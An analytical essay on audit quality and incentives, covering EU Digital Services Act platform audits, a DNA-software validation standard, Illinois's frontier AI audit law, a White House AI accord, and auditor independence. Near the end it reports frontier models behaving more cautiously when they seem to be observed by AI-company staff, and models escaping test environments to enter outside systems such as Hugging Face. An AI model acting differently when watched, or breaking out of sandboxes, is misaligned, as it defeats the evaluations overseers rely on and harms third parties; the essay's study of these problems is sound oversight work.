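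The conclusions on individual obligations are much more favorable than the overall opinions, because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) reports that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. The first audit of the social network X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), lists 78 obligations under the Act. A platform that met 77 of them would get the same overall opinion as one that met none. A negative opinion therefore hardly helps a reader tell a careful platform from a careless one, although it does not give false assurance.

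It is also hard to tell how much the platforms improved, because the second round covered a different set of services and X had replaced an unusually critical auditor.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, on systemic risk, auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act requires a new assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but did not say that any particular launch should have had one, which would have meant deciding what "critical" means.

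### Auditors and the Commission on the same obligations

The Commission enforces the DSA against these platforms, so its investigations can be used to check the auditors' conclusions. There is little to compare for Facebook and TikTok, because EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, including those on systemic risk, the protection of minors and access for researchers. The auditors reasoned that the Commission, which was investigating the platforms, might hold important evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which both firms belong, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

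Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions and argues that an investigation is a reason to look harder. The auditors can cite the Commission's regulation, which lets them withhold a conclusion when they cannot reach reasonable assurance. But it also requires them to adapt their methods when outside evidence raises doubts, which suggests more testing. Openly withholding a conclusion gives nobody false assurance, but the audit then adds nothing on the obligations where a platform is most likely to be in breach.

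X's audit can be compared with the Commission's findings because its first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions despite the investigation. FTI's audit covered the year from August 2023 and was finished in August 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, FTI found that X complied with the duty to give researchers access to data. The Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view six weeks before FTI finished. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) confirmed the breach, for a period that began in August 2023. The Commission's objections included X's narrow view of which researchers qualified, the small amounts of data it offered them, and its ban on their collecting data independently.

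FTI and the Commission formally applied the same legal test, compliance with Article 40(12) of the Act, but the article left room for argument. X maintained that its reading of the eligibility rules was justified and that it had struck a reasonable balance in the absence of Commission guidance. FTI may have accepted a similar argument. It also had about five months for the whole audit, while the Commission spent two years on its case.

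FTI's definition of reasonable assurance may also have contributed. FTI wrote that, "absent any other definition", it took the term to mean comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". But the Commission's regulation, published the month before FTI started work, contains a stricter definition that requires sufficient and appropriate evidence.

The Commission also found that X's advertising archive broke the law, after addressing X's argument about the conclusions of the independent audit. X appears to have tried to use the audit as a shield, but this failed because the regulator, unlike ordinary users of X, could investigate for itself.

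On systemic risk, by contrast, FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions. One of its concerns was X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk. The Commission had not ruled on these obligations when it fined X €120 million for other breaches in December 2025, so it is not yet known whether the Commission agrees with FTI. FTI was stricter than its peers on risk but apparently too lenient on researchers' access, so it is hard to classify auditors as simply good or bad.

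X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's report, which X (2025) published, covers August 2024 to June 2025 and, as Albert notes, draws no conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. X had replaced an auditor that criticised it with one it could expect to stay silent, although companies can have good reasons to change auditors and some EU laws require them to.

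### A consensus standard for DNA software

Goodman and Tréhu wanted standards to rest on consensus where possible. ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, meets that description. The board had to follow the American National Standards Institute's requirements for openness, balance and consensus. ASB 018 covers "probabilistic genotyping" software, which crime laboratories use to analyse complex DNA samples, such as a mixture from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

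LR = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data, if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The result depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. According to its developers, one leading program, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

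Each laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* treats these validations as audits and examines five reports on STRmix, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. The researchers listed every action that a laboratory "shall" take under ASB 018 and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. They then worked out the standard's aims and compared the reports with them. All five reports could be read as compliant, but the audit process fell short of those aims at each of the five stages the researchers examined.

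1. **Scope.** The standard envisages a test of the whole process, including the analyst. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case would not know. In one New York validation, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples.
2. **Expectations.** The reports used words such as "high" and "close" where a reader would need a number. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated people whose DNA was not in the sample up to 1.3% of the time (false positives) and missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. The laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected".
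3. **Testing.** Every laboratory measured accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable.
4. **Judgement.** One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.
5. **Reporting.** Descriptions of the test samples were often too vague for an outsider to check the results.

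The fourth of these matters most, because the main purpose of a validation is to establish which samples the software can handle reliably.

The wording of ASB 018 allowed all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors. A laboratory can meet the second requirement by changing the estimate and noting whether the ratio rises or falls, without measuring how often the software then points to the wrong person. Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard sets no minimum and does not require them to justify their own. It mentions "predetermined specifications" for performance in a definition, but never requires anyone to write them down. It also does not specify who does the work, and the Colorado report suggests that the software's developer did some or all of it.

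Three of the reports predate the standard, so those laboratories could arguably have complied without changing their practices. A standard can reasonably record existing good practice, but these practices fell short of the standard's own aims.

The study examined only five reports, a small sample when about 90 American laboratories use STRmix. Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. The researchers had to infer many of the standard's aims, and two of them often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving software like STRmix. Their result is best taken as evidence of how little the standard demands, which is what they set out to learn.

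### A court that counted compliance

The DNA case also differs from the examples of Facebook, Google and HireVue because a decision-maker said in writing that compliance with a standard had counted. A US federal judge may have to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. One factor is whether standards control how people use the technique. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found the government had shown that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including those of the board that wrote ASB 018. It concluded that "this factor weighs in favor of admissibility".

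The court treated compliance, one of several factors it considered, as a reason for trust, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* shows that a laboratory could comply with ASB 018 after testing very little. This is the mechanism Goodman and Tréhu described, and here a person's liberty may have been at stake. The ruling does not show that the software erred in that case or that the judge would otherwise have excluded its results.

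Judges sometimes exclude results from validated programs. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, the courts did so because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. The courts could make those rulings because the laboratories had established limits. When a validation sets no limits, a defence lawyer has much less basis for challenging a result.

The researchers propose standards that specify who does what, the minimum work required, and the intermediate steps. Before running its tests, a laboratory would have to state which samples it intends to analyse and what result would count as a failure. The standard itself would not have to set the numbers, so each laboratory could adapt the test to its work. This partly addresses Cathy O'Neil's fear that lawmakers will define audits too narrowly, while still preventing laboratories from changing what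 counts as a pass after seeing their results.

### Who should write the standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, by David Manheim and colleagues, argues that publishing more standards could do harm by adding to the inconsistent documents that companies already ignore. It proposes a permanent board that would update audit methods as AI changes and examine how companies develop their systems as well as the finished product. Such a board could have helped with the DSA, where auditors had no agreed view of what an adequate risk assessment looks like. Albert expects their work on systemic risk to add very little until the Commission clarifies what it wants.

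ASB 018 is a warning, however, because a standards board wrote it under rules meant to prevent any one interest from dominating. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* suggests that people who must follow a standard tend to want flexibility, and recommends giving a say to those with the opposite interest, such as defence lawyers. For platforms, these might be researchers who have applied for data or groups that report illegal posts. A board mainly of auditors and the companies they audit would probably write a standard close to what they already do.

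In Europe, the audit industry has in effect begun to write its own rules. Several reports left out material on the basis of the European Contact Group's advice on investigations, and Albert notes that the Commission has not formally responded. Before the first reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would standardise the work around their own habits, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would crowd out more ambitious research methods.

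The first round of audits confirmed part of this. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits, and their reports contain little of the large-scale testing that academic researchers do. Few other firms could staff audits this large within months, which may partly explain why these three dominate. Still, an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason not to be the strictest in the market, and X's treatment of FTI probably discouraged other auditors from being strict.

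A standards board would not remove that incentive as long as platforms choose their own auditors. Goodman and Tréhu discuss a proposal that comes closer, in which Ben Wagner and co-authors call for "auditing intermediaries", independent of governments and platforms, to check the data that platforms disclose. If such an intermediary also appointed the auditors, a platform could not replace an auditor for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

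## Outside audits of leading AI developers

Eighteen months after circulating the audit-washing paper, Goodman put its advice into the NTIA's March 2024 accountability report, a federal document that drew on more than 1,400 public comments. The report cites audit-washing as a risk but still recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems.

The two positions are compatible because the report treats an audit as one part of a process in which companies disclose information and give access, independent evaluators use both, and their findings lead to consequences such as liability or regulation. Goodman and the NTIA's staff therefore also recommended guidelines for designing audits and certifying auditors, and suggested that the government keep a registry of audits. They wanted compulsory evaluation only "in some circumstances". The weak point is timing,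 because they acknowledged that standards still needed much more work, and an agency that made audits compulsory at once would have created the kind of vague duty that Goodman and Tréhu had criticised.

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that audits divert resources from innovation. This is a serious concern for small firms, but less so for the handful of companies that can afford to train the most capable models. For those companies, skilled people are probably scarcer than money. Anyone who can audit a frontier model could instead be making one safer, so an audit from which nobody learns anything wastes time that could have gone to safety work.

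The report's recommendations relied on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A state enacted the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers.

### Illinois's audit law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. He did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits it requires start a year later. According to Cooley (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most significant duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

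California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, and Illinois borrowed much from them. But California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their law, SB 53, before passing it, and New York's RAISE Act has none. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, explains the thinking behind California's approach. AI changes so fast that regulating early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Singer and his co-authors consider this a critical first step but think California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

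Illinois relies on private auditors for part of its verification of AI developers, and the public gets a summary of the audit. MS Law Group, describing the bill before Governor Pritzker signed it, said auditors must check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

A developer that sets itself an undemanding framework could pass easily, as with the platforms' benchmarks in Europe. The search for material gaps might prevent this, but only if auditors look for dangers the framework omits as well as the company's failures to follow it. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to look only for the failures.

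Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the state's rules and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For the smallest company subject to the audit duty, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost more, so the wording of the public summary is important.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create independent oversight of AI companies. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) praised the bill for creating a market in verification and expressed hope that verification would become a "trusted signal", as financial audits did. Financial audits took decades to earn that trust. If customers trust AI verification sooner, a weak audit will help a company as much as a strong one.

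### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The two-page text asks for four layers of control:

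1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

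The board committee is a sensible answer to the problem with Facebook's civil rights audit, where nothing obliged the company to act on the auditors' findings. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord also set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date.

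The timetable is awkward because it allows a company to hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. The company could also truthfully announce in January that it has an independent safety auditor, even though the auditor has not yet examined anything. No company has done this so far.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An independent third party that the developer retains | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
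| What | The developer's compliance with its own framework, its internal controls and any material gaps | Whether the company's controls on its frontier models work |
| Why | To verify published safety commitments | To check voluntary commitments |
| How | Every year from 2028, with a public summary | By standards that the companies will set, with no completion date |
| Consequences | Civil penalties for breaking the law | Oversight by a board committee, with no legal penalty |

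Both texts call the auditor independent, although both describe second-party audits. Avani Desai wrote in Fortune that the accord never specifies who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a developer that hires a firm to test a narrow set of controls and gets a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. HireVue's press release encouraged almost exactly this mistake. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Her criticism of the accord is correct, although she runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stricter rules on who may do them would probably favour established firms like hers.

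### Levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for a better audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out before any of these arrangements. It calls for outsiders to verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and to judge their practices against relevant standards. Its 48 authors include people from organisations that evaluate AI models or might be paid to audit them, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Not every author endorses every claim.

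The central proposal is that an audit report should state how much confidence it justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. An auditor at the top level could rule out significant deception by the company.

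Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would use more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A scale like this would help reduce false assurance, because a customer would hear that a company had passed at level 1, not just that it had passed. But it would work only if people understood the scale. Level 1 certifies what the most careful companies already do, and "assurance level 1" may sound more impressive to a customer than it should. Even at level 2, the auditor could not rule out that the company had deceived everyone.

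The levels differ in how much access auditors get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models' internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. Developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Conditions may have worsened. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), testers said they sometimes had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

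The proposal also addresses how quickly findings go out of date, which is rarely a problem in annual audits of company accounts. Developers change their models so often that a correct finding may mislead people within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Audits under Illinois's law, by contrast, are annual. A yearly check makes sense for things that change slowly, such as governance, but it could leave customers relying on a verdict about a model that the company has since replaced.

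The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, is more doubtful about what outside assessment can deliver. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law as one whose scope is too narrow to change much. A companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

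These warnings also apply to Brundage and colleagues' scheme. Deep access helps an auditor who knows what to look for, but it doesn't help when the necessary test doesn't exist, and it doesn't determine which harms the audit should cover. The scheme covers theft of user data and social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as catastrophes. But an auditor with limited time must still choose which harms to examine, and the company paying for the audit will have its own preferences about that choice.

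### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has offered outsiders unusually good access. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

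Evelyn Aswad's sceptically titled article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations: Some Inconvenient Questions* (2026), published in the online journal Just Security, asks whether this arrangement would produce meaningful oversight. Two experts who spoke to Krywko were openly critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects political and commercial considerations to decide what Anthropic removes.

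Chiodo's advice makes this problem harder to avoid. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors above all need access to people. Spending months with a company's staff helps an outsider find the problems, but it can also make the outsider fond of the staff. Rotating evaluators would help, as would letting someone other than Anthropic decide disputed redactions. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is valuable, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic follows it unless evaluators are at least allowed to say publicly that they disagree with a redaction.

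A model's behaviour may also mislead an auditor. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models had sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, while newer ones no longer did. An honest auditor with full access could therefore certify behaviour that ordinary users do not get. Chiodo would sample models' behaviour when they show no sign of detecting an observer. Steinhardt objects that random sampling does not help researchers anticipate new problems.

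### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the accord, the company hires its own auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

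Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years. These factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

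The finding about incentives probably applies to AI. Gujarat's auditors had a clear standard and a simple measurement to make, and they still reported what their clients wanted to hear. If that happens with a number anyone can check, it could happen more easily with a judgement about whether a company's safety controls are adequate. The European experience also supports this, since X replaced the one auditor that had criticised its handling of systemic risk.

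The remedy is harder to transfer to AI. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so their main comparison cannot show what random assignment would achieve alone. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how to test the same AI model, which makes it hard to tell which of them was inaccurate. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, while few organisations can examine a frontier model. The factories had reason to clean up because a regulator with legal powers read the reports, and no regulator has that role under the White House accord.

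Central payment seems easier to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either produce the evidence for their own safety claims or choose the assessors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Such a body could do some of what repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

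Money from the company is only one source of pressure on evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard overlooks evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending offers from them, and that it cannot stop evaluators from going easy on a company to keep their access. He wrote this on his personal blog and is plainly hostile to the Forum, but his point about access is hard to answer, because an unpaid evaluator who needs access again next year has much the same incentive to be lenient as a paid one.

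People often move between auditors and AI developers. One of the Carnegie report's writers is now at Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. This does not discredit their work, and a rule against all such moves would leave very few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### What employees can tell an auditor

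Some of the behaviour auditors most need to know about happens during a company's own tests. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who studied only the finished product could miss such incidents if the company did not disclose them.

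If Chiodo is right that auditors need people more than documents, an auditor learns most from employees who speak freely. But a company has legitimate secrets, including some that could help an attacker, and even a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. Employees who are unsure what the company allows have a reason to say little, whatever the auditor's qualifications and whoever pays its fee.

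An audit rule could reduce the problem by stating in advance what employees may tell the auditor and protecting those who stay within those limits. Illinois's law is a start. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. That protection would be most useful to an auditor if it also covered ordinary conversations, in which an employee may mention a problem without thinking of it as a complaint.
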